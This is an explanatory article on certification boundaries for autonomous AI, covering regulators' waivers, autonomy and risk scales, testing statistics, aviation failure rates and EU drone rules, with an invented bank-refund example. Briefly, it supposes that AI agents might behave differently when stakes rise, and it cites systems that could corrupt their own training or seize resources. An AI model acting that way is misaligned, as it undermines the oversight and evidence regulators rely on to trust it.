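# Certification boundaries for autonomous AI: which decisions need no prior approval, and why low-risk ones come first

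## What certification is and where its boundary can be drawn

In certification, an independent body confirms that a system meets a stated standard before it is used. In the United States, aircraft, radio transmitters and fairground rides all go through some form of it. Certification is harder for software that makes its own decisions, because a single program may make thousands of decisions a day, most of them trivial and a few grave, and a regulator must settle which ones need outside approval first. The certification boundary separates the decisions a system may make without certification from those that need it.

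Several regulators have begun by exempting low-risk decisions, where a mistake does little harm, from prior approval. Riskier decisions still require prior approval or are left to people.

### Certification and its weaker relatives

The vocabulary comes from product standards. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, breaks conformity assessment into steps. Someone tests, inspects or audits the product to gather evidence. Someone then decides whether the evidence shows that the product meets the requirements and, if it does, issues a statement saying so. The statement is a supplier's declaration of conformity if the manufacturer issues it, and a certification if it comes from a body independent of both manufacturer and user. The same tests can support either kind of statement.

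Not everyone uses the term this way. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) counts self-certification as a kind of certification, while noting the conflict of interest it creates. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), advises against the term "self-certification" because readers may confuse it with the work of certification bodies. The narrow sense is more useful for autonomous systems. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) adopts it, describing certification as an independent body's legal, rather than scientific, assessment of whether the system complies with the regulations. Even with independent certification, different organisations may examine the system and grant the certificate. *AI Certification* calls the first the assessor and the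 second the certifier, and a government agency may certify a system that only a consulting firm has examined.

Under self-declaration, the supplier itself attests that its product meets the standard, without an outside body. According to Carnahan and Phelps, this generally suits cases where a faulty product has mild consequences, where penalties for selling one are adequate, or where somebody can take bad products off the market. Their companion guide, *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (2018), advises agencies to weigh the severity and likely frequency of harm against what it costs everyone to prove conformity. Its questions for agencies include whether the industry has a record of compliance, whether the fear of lawsuits deters bad products, and how likely a recall is. The answer is an estimate, and the guide states explicitly that no calculation yields it.

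Registration requires less than certification. An operator gives an authority its name and the identity of the system, and the authority lists both. Officials can then trace the operator after an accident, but nobody examines the system beforehand. If a class of systems is exempt, the rule does not apply to it. The operator does not have to apply, declare anything or register, so the regulator may not know that the system exists.

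For AI, a waiver is a regulator's time-limited agreement not to enforce a licensing rule against a named system, while the rule itself stays in force. Aviation has long used a similar device. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, explains in *Part 107 Waivers* that drone pilots may depart from certain rules if they show that they can fly safely by other methods. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for the company Drone Express exempts it from four rules, including the one that the pilot must keep the drone in sight, from 25 August 2025 to 30 June 2027. In exchange, the company accepts 33 conditions, including no flights at night, a maximum weight of 25 pounds, a working parachute and no change of drone model. Two of the conditions combine the waiver with registration and declarations of compliance, since the company must keep a list of its drones by registration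 number and each drone must appear on the FAA's list of accepted declarations.

Waivers vary in how much examination they involve. The FAA reviewed Drone Express's application and found that the company could fly safely under the conditions, which is close to certifying one operator's plan. A Utah waiver gives less assurance. Under the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since 6 May 2026, a state office may sign an agreement that lets a company use AI "despite a law or rule" that would otherwise prevent it. The applicant must show technical competence, enough money, benefits to consumers that may outweigh the risks, a plan for monitoring those risks, and a trial of suitably limited scale. An agreement runs for up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by 12 months each time, for a maximum of three years. The office may end it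 at any time for any reason. Taking part "does not constitute an endorsement or approval from the state".

Ordinary law still applies under all of these arrangements. A company with a Utah agreement must obey every law that the agreement does not expressly waive, modify or clarify, and the state accepts no responsibility for damage. Drone Express's certificate does not affect state law or local ordinances. So the operator of an uncertified system avoids a check in advance, but a customer whom the system has wronged can generally still sue, and a consumer protection authority can still act. Certification does not give immunity either, since under the IEC's definition a statement of conformity carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own.

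It is less clear how much reassurance liability offers when no person made the decision. In *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of US workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) treat responsibility for losses caused by a fully autonomous system as an open question. They also ask whether liability waivers for manufacturers would weaken the pressure to build safe vehicles.

### Decision, system or operating domain

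The obvious unit for a certification boundary is the single decision. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents (programs that act through software tools), rates each type of action from 0 to 1 by how hard it is to undo. Reading or searching scores 0.00, a database entry with a rollback option 0.20, an outgoing email 0.80, a committed payment 0.90 and a permanent deletion 1.00. If a regulator drew the line at 0.50, for example, the same agent could search a customer's file without certification but would need it to email the customer. The ratings are defaults, and companies should change them where backups or approval steps make an action easier to reverse.

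Drawing the boundary around the whole system is easier to administer, because the regulator has one thing to examine and one certificate to look for. One component of the risk score in *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for companies that run AI agents, takes this approach. It counts the tools registered to an agent, weighted by how dangerous each one is, regardless of how often the agent uses them. Judging the whole system is crude, however, because a system that sorts mail all day and moves money once a month gets a single verdict for both.

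The boundary can also follow the operating domain, meaning the stated conditions (place, users, inputs, limits) within which a system may decide. Many of Drone Express's conditions are of this kind, such as daylight, a ceiling of 400 feet and a geofence (a virtual fence in software) around the approved area. Utah's agreements may likewise limit the number and type of users and the places of use. Boundaries are drawn this way because, as Topcu and colleagues found, an assurance holds only in the context it was worked out for. A drone that is safe over a field may be dangerous over a playground, even with the same code. In practice regulators combine different kinds of boundary. The Drone Express waiver, for example, fixes the make and model of the aircraft as well as the conditions of flight.

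### Why autonomy and risk need separate scales

Autonomy and risk are different measures, so a system that runs without a human does not necessarily need certification. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, defines an agent's risk as the probability that it breaks a rule times the expected severity of the result. Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without people. Fisher and colleagues divide it into level and scope. Two robot vacuum cleaners may need the same amount of supervision, and so have the same level of autonomy, but one that steers itself and chooses its cleaning times has greater scope than one that only steers itself.

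*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from an agent's capability and the environment it operates in. An agent can be very capable and still have low autonomy if it must consult its user before each step. A program that can only run calculations in the background, all day and unsupervised, has high autonomy but can do little harm.

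Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for how much an action's risk and autonomy can differ. The company had its model Claude rate 998,481 individual agent actions from 1 to 10, separately for risk and autonomy, then averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A rule based on autonomy alone would cover the reminders but not the medical records. The exact numbers deserve some caution because a model did the rating and Anthropic could not tell which actions were simulations, but the mismatch between risk and autonomy does not depend on exact values.

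Autonomy and impact are separate scales, but they can rise together. *Defining AI Agents* links greater autonomy to a higher likelihood of harmful behaviour, and one reason is that a person who approves each step can stop a bad one. *Recursive Governance* scores the two separately. Impact runs from 1 to 10 and measures the greatest harm a wrong output could do. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. A regulator who has both scores can allow autonomy of 5 where impact is 2 and refuse it where impact is 9.

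### Permitted pairs that grow and shrink

One notation can describe all of these lines. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the fixed test that a system passes or fails once with a set of permitted pairs of uses and contexts, which the certifier revises as evidence comes in. If U is the set of possible uses and C the set of contexts, the permitted set P is a subset of U × C. For example, P may include ⟨deliver parcels, countryside by day⟩ but not ⟨deliver parcels, city by night⟩. In the paper, P contains the pairs a certifier has approved. P can also be defined as the pairs a regulator has exempted from approval, which are those on the free side of the certification boundary.

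They model dynamic certification on drug approval. The US Food and Drug Administration first approves a drug for narrow uses under close monitoring, then approves wider uses as later studies show that it is safe and effective. They call this an "existence proof" that dynamic certification can work, though they concede that the procedures do not carry over directly to software. Testing has three stages. Early-phase testing uses the laboratory and mathematical models. Transitional testing puts the system into real but controlled surroundings to find where it fails, and so locate the edge of P. Confirmatory testing is supervised use inside P. An unexpected result at any stage can send the system back to an earlier one.

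A toy model shows how evidence can determine the boundary. A delivery drone loses its radio link with probability p₁, lands on the spot, and regains the link with probability p₂. If it lands where a delivery robot is standing, the two collide. Assuming p₁ and p₂ are equal, the drone delivers its parcel without a collision at least about 93 per cent of the time. If later tests show that they differ, the designer might permit only places where p₁ is at most 0.15. With the drone unchanged, a suburb could then fall within P while a city centre stays outside until more signal towers are built.

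*Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) also proposes that overseers restrict or revoke permissions when performance degrades or new risks appear. Expanding permissions can build on an existing certificate. Once a pair is certified, according to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), the developer has to document and test only what has changed, and run regression tests to check that the change broke nothing that worked before.

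This approach offers a way around what Topcu and colleagues call a chicken-or-egg dilemma: nobody should deploy a system at scale without assurance, which cannot be completed until the system is deployed at scale. A narrow first pair gets the process started. The certifier's hardest judgement is still how far good performance in one context supports permission in the next. For example, a thousand daylight flights without incident are weak evidence that a system can fly safely at night.

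### An invented example: refunds on disputed card charges

Suppose a bank has a system that handles disputed card charges. The system may refund a charge immediately, without certification, if the dispute falls within a boundary the regulator has set. Every other dispute is escalated (handed to a member of staff) unless the bank obtains certification for the system. The system may never refuse a refund.

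The regulator could set the line by amount, at €50. It could set it by customer, and free only disputes from accounts at least two years old. Or it could set it by type of dispute, and free only double charges, where a shop has billed the same purchase twice. Four disputes arrive one morning:

| Dispute | Line by amount | Line by customer | Line by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| €30 lunch, billed twice; account ten years old | system | system | system |
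| €40 charge the customer does not recognise; account two weeks old | system | staff | staff |
| €300 coat, not as described; account ten years old | staff | system | staff |
| €400 hotel bill, billed twice; account two weeks old | staff | staff | system |

Every boundary exempts the lunch dispute from prior approval. Each also exempts one other dispute, which differs between boundaries because each is based on a different idea of what makes a refund safe.

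A €50 limit on each refund caps severity, which is how bad the outcome of one wrong decision can be. It doesn't cap exposure, which is the number of decisions and the number of people they affect. If the system makes 100,000 refunds a month at an average of €25, and 4 per cent are wrong, the bank loses €100,000 a month in sums too small for anyone to notice individually. Fraudsters who learn of the limit will also file claims just under it, for €49.

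A line drawn by customer relies on the customer's track record. It doesn't cap the loss, and it makes newcomers wait. Newcomers are more often young people or recent immigrants, so discrimination law may well apply even though no certifier is involved. A line drawn by type depends on how easily the bank can check the facts. The bank can find two identical entries from one shop in its own records, whereas the quality of a coat is a matter of opinion. But this line works only if the types are sorted accurately. If the bank takes the type from a box on the customer's form, customers in a hurry will soon learn which box gets a faster decision.

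The regulator can combine the three. It might start with one pair, in which the use is refunding a double charge and the context is any account and any sum up to €50. Staff then re-examine a sample of refunds for six months. If they would have decided nearly all of them the same way, the regulator raises the ceiling to €200. If a gang then starts double-billing through its own shops, the regulator lowers the ceiling again or removes the pair. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* rates a committed payment at 0.90 on its scale, but a bank that credits the money provisionally and can take it back within 30 days has a case for a lower rating and a higher limit.

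## Why low-risk decisions come first

Regulators have four reasons to free low-risk decisions from prior approval first. Each mistake does little harm, people can usually put it right, the regulator gains experience at little risk, and testing can show whether a system meets the modest safety standard required. These reasons do not always apply together. An email that gives the wrong time for a meeting does little harm, but nobody can unsend it. A bank can reverse a large transfer to the wrong account, but only if somebody notices in time.

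### Small losses and correctable mistakes

If a system makes N decisions, gets a share p of them wrong and loses at most s on each wrong one, the expected loss is at most N × p × s. Nobody knows p for a new system. But a regulator can limit s and N, for instance by capping each payment and the number of customers. The total loss then can't exceed N × s, even if every decision is wrong. If one mistake can kill somebody, that bound is unacceptable at any useful value of N.

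The AI researcher Paul Christiano based a definition of low risk on the second reason, that people can correct mistakes. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), an essay on getting AI systems to do what people intend, he calls a situation low-stakes if no handful of decisions makes much difference. What matters is the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain it. The definition rules out any system that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people, because retraining would then come too late.

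Christiano also gives a formal version, in which a system makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the largest difference that any one decision can make to the final outcome, assuming that all later decisions are good. Let k be the delay before correction, counted in decisions, so that what happens at step t can influence the system's behaviour from step t + k onwards. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. A hundred times as many decisions would make this bound ten times as large, so the bound on the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows.

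The useful quantity for a regulator is ρk, the damage a system can do before anyone retrains it. The invented bank has a €50 ceiling and makes 100,000 refunds a month, so ρk is €5 million with monthly correction and about €170,000 with daily correction. Correcting the system more often can therefore lower the risk of a decision as effectively as lowering the ceiling.

Christiano acknowledges a gap in the formal argument. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for convex problems, in which a learning system cannot get stuck at a poor solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but he expects a similar result on heuristic grounds. In practice, retraining also helps only if somebody recognises the bad decisions. Christiano argues that even in a world where every large change takes thousands of small steps, AI could do great damage if people did not understand the steps.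 Capping the stakes of each decision gives little protection against repeated mistakes in the same direction, such as a slight bias in ranking job applicants.

### What a regulator learns from early cases

In aviation, the main argument for starting with low-risk uses is that the regulator doesn't yet know how to judge AI. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* appeared in 2024, four years after the European regulator's equivalent, according to AIN's *FAA Publishes First Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). One of the roadmap's principles is to "gain experience in lower-risk applications". The FAA bases its approach on what it calls the safety continuum, the range of risk that society accepts for different kinds of flying. People expect the highest safety from scheduled passenger flights and accept less from experimental aircraft and small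 drones. Within an aircraft, the FAA suggests allowing AI first in functions whose failure would be minor, then in more critical functions as experience grows.

The FAA needs this experience because its usual method doesn't work for trained neural networks. Engineers normally derive the requirements for each component from those for the whole aircraft, and show how one follows from the other. Nobody can do this for a network with thousands of learned weights. The FAA therefore agrees on the evidence with each company, project by project, instead of prescribing one kind for all AI. It also hosts open meetings where companies can share what they have learned. It wants the burden of proof to match the risk, because demanding too much for low-risk uses would prevent regulators from gaining the experience they need for high-risk ones.

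The learning argument supports starting with low-risk functions, but not necessarily leaving them uncertified. The FAA has in mind projects that its staff examine under lighter requirements. A regulator may not know that an exempt system exists, so if it relies on this argument, it has to require some reporting as a condition of the exemption.

### How many trials a safety claim needs

The fourth reason is statistical. Suppose that a system fails each trial with probability p, and that a regulator wants to show that its failure rate is below that value. The chance that the system gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have confidence C, the regulator picks n large enough that a system with failure rate p would pass with probability no higher than 1 − C:

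(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

At 95 per cent confidence, showing a failure rate below 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. Showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. For a small failure-rate limit p, the number of trials needed is about 3/p, because ln 0.05 is close to −3, so a limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as much testing.

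The 95 per cent is the chance that the test rejects a system that fails 1 per cent of the time. Such a system would still pass about one test in twenty, so a developer who quietly repeats the test fourteen times has a slightly better than even chance of getting it through. The test also rejects many good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, gets through 299 trials only 22 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1 per cent gets through 74 per cent of the time. The regulator can allow one failure if it raises the number of trials to 473 and sets this rule before testing begins.

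The formula rests on three assumptions:

- The trials are independent. A thousand nearly identical cases contain much less information than a thousand different ones.
- The system does not change. The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. For the second kind, evidence about last month's version may not hold for today's.
- The inputs are representative. A summer of safe driving is a poor sample of winter roads.

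Someone must also be able to recognise a failure. A drone crash is obvious, but it is hard to tell when a program has turned down a loan that the applicant would have repaid.

Low-risk decisions fit this method well, partly because errors during the trials do little harm. The bank risks no more than €14,950 in 299 live refunds of at most €50 each. If a wrong decision could kill someone, 299 live trials might be the most dangerous part of the project.

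### Aviation's tolerated failure rates

In aviation, the tolerated rate of a failure drops steeply as its severity rises. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on the safety of systems in large aeroplanes, sorts failures into five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Failures in the mildest class may still inconvenience passengers. Major failures must be "remote", hazardous ones "extremely remote" and catastrophic ones "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type.

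Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, gives the figures for these terms. The table's rate for minor failures, one per thousand flight hours, comes from European rules for vertical take-off aircraft, as reported by the International Federation of Airworthiness. The last two columns apply the formula at 95 per cent confidence.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying non-stop |
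|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 340,000 years |

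The one-in-a-billion figure began as a policy choice. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* traces it to a requirement that a given system have less than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophic accident in 10 million flight hours. Dividing 1 in 100 by 10 million hours gives one in a billion per hour.

Testing is feasible for the top row of the table, and for the second row with a fleet. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows that it is infeasible for the bottom row. The paper considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would need 114 years.

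They also checked whether repairs could shorten the wait. The failure rate falls as developers fix faults, so developers may be able to extrapolate the trend. For one program with data on six successive repairs, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Waiting for the last of these to appear would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

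Butler and Finelli found one exception, which matters for office decisions. If a system receives only one input a day in real use, and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing them this way saves no time. An office program that decides a few cases a day could in principle run through decades of work in an afternoon. But Butler and Finelli point out that somebody must also check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

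Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, their target was the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. At the time, the most experienced developer had driven about 1.3 million. They concluded that test driving alone could not prove such cars safe before sale, and this conclusion has held up better than the comparison with 2016 fleets. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), defends the conclusion provided that accident-free driving is the only evidence. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) still estimates that a meaningful evaluation would take billions of miles,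 and calls the problem the "curse of rarity".

Aviation did not solve this problem for its own software. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that Western regulators ask developers to show they followed demanding engineering practices, not to prove statistically that the software has no dangerous design faults. This has worked well for conventional code, but it relies on tracing requirements, which cannot be done in the same way for neural networks. Neither evidence of good engineering practice nor testing is therefore currently enough for AI in the most critical functions, which is the strongest reason for starting with low-risk decisions.

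### How past safe operation can justify more

The ordinary practice of starting small and expanding if nothing goes wrong falls between a few hundred trials and a billion hours of operation. Bishop and his co-authors worked out how much expansion a clean record can justify. They ask how likely the system is to get through its next stretch of operation without an accident, which is easier to answer than whether its failure rate is below one in a billion.

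The method is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. Before the system operates, an assessor estimates the probability that it has no fault that could cause an accident. Suppose the estimate is 90 per cent, based on the quality of the design and earlier tests. That leaves a 10 per cent chance that the system has a fault that would cause accidents at an unknown rate. The method is called "conservative" because it uses whichever rate gives the worst prediction.

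The worst case is a fault that causes accidents at a moderate rate, because a common fault would already have caused one and a very rare fault will probably stay hidden for years. Suppose a system has run for one year without an accident and will operate in the same way for five more. The worst case is then a fault with a 69 per cent chance of staying hidden for one year. The clean year lowers the probability that this fault exists from 10 to about 7 per cent. If it does exist, it has an 84 per cent chance of causing an accident within the next five years. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a risk of 6 per cent, so the assessor can be 94 per cent confident of five more years without an accident.

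Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the period over which the required confidence holds. To have 95 per cent confidence over a future period as long as the system's past operation, an assessor must start out 82 per cent sure that the system has no dangerous faults. For a period five times as long as past operation, the assessor must start at 92 per cent. For one a hundred times as long, the starting figure is 95 per cent, so the confidence comes almost entirely from the assessor's original belief rather than the operating record. An assessor who starts at 50 per cent can extend operation by only a fifth of its past length.

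A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. An allowance of m times the past operation then lasts only √(m + 1) − 1 times the past period, so with m = 5 one good year supports about another year and a half. Sudden expansion shortens this further. In one of their examples, a manufacturer doubles production after five years, and the allowance lasts 5.8 years instead of 7.2. They also describe a cautious start with self-driving test cars, where the required confidence is 90 per cent and the allowance is three times past operation. The developer runs one car for a month, then three for a month, then nine for a month. If it stops expanding there, its 13 vehicle-months of operation allow another 39, enough to run nine cars for a little over four months.

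The method works only if the vehicle and the way people use it stay the same or change for the better. A single accident also destroys the confidence, which is reasonable in the first 100,000 kilometres but useless for a large fleet, which will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe. Most importantly, somebody has to justify the starting belief. Bishop et al. consider high starting confidence plausible for a crane in a factory or a truck in a mine, where a simple monitor can stop the machine, but not for a car meant for all public roads. The method therefore favours narrow operating domains as well as low stakes.

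Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions that carry evidence over from one version of a system to the next, if developers can support the assumption that the change was an improvement. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of driving situation, so that good results on a dry motorway do not hide poor ones in rain. The largest claims must still rest mostly on evidence gathered before operation. If an assessor could assume with 90 per cent confidence that self-driving cars were a hundred times safer than the average human driver, the 275 million miles would fall to 69 million.

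Gradual expansion makes sense even for certified systems, because certifiers can be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. Strigini (2025) supposes that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of an accident per flight, while the other 10 per cent have a one-in-a-hundred chance. A passenger who knows only that the model is certified then faces a risk of about one in a thousand. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the certificate is mistaken, and only safe operation under close watch reduces it.

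### Fixing the limit before the test

All of these calculations need a target failure rate, but Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find no major AI regulatory framework that puts a number on acceptable risk. They propose that a regulator first publicly set δ, the highest acceptable failure rate, and ε, the range of inputs over which it must hold. The developer then runs a statistical test, and the system passes if the upper bound on its failure rate does not exceed δ. The order matters because δ is a value judgement, like a speed limit, and a developer who sees the results first will be tempted to choose a limit that the system meets.

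The test uses two existing tools, RoMA and its extension gRoMA, and needs no access to the network's internals. RoMA takes a correctly classified input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies with glare, scratches or noise. For each copy, it records the highest score the network gives to a wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA can calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a safety margin.

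An independent laboratory can repeat this result, and a later test can overturn it. The result is narrower than "failure rate" suggests, because gRoMA starts from inputs that the network already gets right and measures how easily disturbances make it wrong. It does not count a pedestrian whom the network misses in a clear picture. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks and anything outside ε, and they warn that random sampling may miss a small cluster of disastrous inputs. When language models are tested with random typing errors, the scores often do not follow a normal distribution, in which case the formal guarantee no longer applies.

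The proposal's example is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. It describes the procedure but reports no measured failure rate for a real system, and measuring one would probably be difficult. With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if the network scores perfectly on every one. Assuming a normal curve does not solve the problem, because a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a few thousand samples cannot show whether the curve still fits that far out. In one check on a language model, RoMA's estimate was within 0.17 percentage points of the exact value, which is very accurate for a limit of 5 per cent but far too imprecise for one in a billion. With a limit of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the margin requires about 15,000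 images, which any developer can manage. The proposal is therefore most practical for the modest limits that suit low-risk decisions, rather than for automatic braking.

Littlewood similarly concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming for software in general is "relatively modest".

### The cost of making high-stakes work wait

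One objection is that this order puts the least valuable uses first. Sorting mail faster helps a little, whereas better diagnosis or safer driving could save many lives, since people make mistakes at both. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) argues that if imperfect driverless cars reach the road early, they may improve sooner and save more lives overall than if everyone waits for near-perfect ones. Waiting also harms people, though nobody can identify which ones.

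Low-risk decisions come first partly because high-stakes systems can still come into use once they are certified, so the drawback of making them wait is the delay and expense of the check. RAND also gives a non-statistical reason for caution. A crash by an immature self-driving car could cause enough backlash to stop the whole industry, and the lives it would have saved would be lost.

Some high-stakes work may need relatively few trials under the sample-size formula. The number depends on the failure rate that the regulator will tolerate, which can be fairly high where people do badly. If doctors miss a condition in one case out of twenty, a program can show that it does better with 59 correct answers in a row. The test can use old records where the diagnosis is now certain, so it puts no patient at risk. Driving requires far more trials because human drivers cause so few deaths per mile.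 A machine needs hundreds of millions of miles to show that it is as safe, even though those deaths added up to more than 32,000 in the United States in 2013.

The objection holds for tasks that people often get wrong and that developers can test on past cases. Regulators should certify systems for these tasks early, without first demanding a long series of trivial uses. They should still require certification, because a program that does worse than doctors would do serious harm before anyone found out.

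### From easy cases to hard ones

The other objection is to working upwards from low-risk decisions. If success in easy cases is weak evidence about hard ones, years of low-risk use will build confidence without much evidence. Butler and Finelli make this argument more precisely for software. Researchers can check a method of predicting reliability only on software that fails often enough to observe. The same method may not work for software that almost never fails, and no practical experiment would reveal the problem. Christiano gives a similar warning in his essay. He divides the alignment problem roughly into low-stakes decisions and the handling of catastrophes, and solving the first leaves the second unsolved.

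The objection is largely correct about the systems themselves. The formula assumes representative inputs, and harder cases are by definition different. A program's record of 2,995 flawless double-charge refunds is no evidence of how it would handle disputes over the quality of a coat. AI agents raise a further doubt because they might behave differently when more is at stake. Whether their conduct carries over between tasks has to be tested by experiment.

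Some things do carry over from low-risk decisions to riskier ones. An authority that has handled a hundred minor incidents knows which records to demand, how developers describe their tests and how long a recall takes. The FAA's argument for starting with low-risk uses relies more on this knowledge of assurance methods than on any one system's record. Failures are also more informative than successes. Butler and Finelli observe that experiments on ordinary software can show that a reliability model is wrong, but never that it is right for the most reliable software. Similarly, a system that cannot stay within its limits on easy work gives a regulator good reason to refuse it harder work. One that succeeds has earned a trial in the next domain, where its count of failure-free trials starts again from zero.

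## Drones in the European Union

Many drones fly in the EU without prior approval, but operators cannot automatically rely on the record of those flights when they plan riskier ones, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's official guidance, *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), which has applied since the end of 2020, sorts drone flights into three categories. In the open category, the operator needs no authorisation or declaration before a flight. In the specific category, the operator normally assesses the risks of the flight and asks the national aviation authority to authorise it. In the certified category, both the drone and the operator need certificates, and the pilot may need a licence. This category covers certified drones that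 fly over crowds, carry people, or carry dangerous goods that could put others at high risk in an accident. An authority can also move a flight into this category if the risk cannot be controlled without certification.

The category applies to the flight, so the same drone can fall under different categories on the same day. When a farmer inspects a field with a small drone, the flight is usually in the open category, but it leaves that category if the drone goes behind a hill and out of the farmer's sight.

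### The limits of the open category

A flight is in the open category only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The drone weighs less than 25 kg at take-off, including its cargo.
- It stays within 120 metres of the ground, with a small allowance for passing over tall obstacles.
- The pilot can see it without aids. The exceptions are flights with an observer standing beside the pilot, and a "follow-me" mode in which the drone trails the pilot at up to 50 metres.
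- It keeps a safe distance from people and never flies over a crowd too dense for people to move away.
- It carries no dangerous goods and drops nothing.
- It has a class mark from C0 to C4, or is home-built, or is an older model that went on sale before 2024.

Three subcategories spell out what a safe distance is. "Bystanders" here means people who are not taking part in the flight.

| Subcategory | Main types of drone | Distance from people | Pilot's exam |
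|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Under 250 g, or class C0 or C1 | May pass over bystanders; with a C1 drone, the pilot must expect not to | Online exam for C1 only |
| A2 | Class C2 | 30 metres from bystanders, or 5 metres in low-speed mode | Online exam, practice flights and a second exam |
| A3 | Class C2 to C4, or home-built under 25 kg | Nobody in danger within range, and 150 metres from built-up or recreational areas | Online exam |

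The online exam has 40 multiple-choice questions, and the pass mark is 75 per cent. Operators must also register if their drone weighs 250 grams or more, could hit a person with more than 80 joules of energy, or has a camera and is not a toy. The manufacturer supplies a declaration of conformity with each class-marked drone. No authority examines a flight in the open category before it takes place.

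Limiting weight and height makes sense because they largely determine how hard a falling drone can hit. At 120 metres, a 25 kg drone has about 29,000 joules of energy from its height alone, a hundred times as much as a 250-gram drone at the same height. Air resistance removes some of this energy as the drone falls, but the heavy drone still needs far more room.

### Automatic and autonomous flight

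EASA allows automatic drones in all three categories but excludes autonomous drones from the open category. *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?*, published by EASA, defines an automatic drone as one that follows a route the operator set before take-off, while a pilot stands ready to take over if something unexpected happens. An autonomous drone uses artificial intelligence to handle unexpected events without a pilot.

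The regulation defines autonomy differently, as an operation in which the pilot is unable to intervene, whether or not the drone uses AI. Under this definition, a simple drone that follows a stored route with its receiver switched off is flying autonomously, but a much more sophisticated one that plans its own route and avoids birds is not if its pilot can still take control. This definition is more practical for regulators because they don't have to decide how intelligent the software is.

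EASA's reading that autonomous flight is banned in the open category is well founded, although no single sentence in the rules bans it outright. The ban follows from two duties together: the operator must designate a pilot for every flight, and the pilot must be able to maintain control of the drone. In the specific category, by contrast, the European Commission expressly provides for autonomous operations, in which the operator must allocate the pilot's tasks in some other way.

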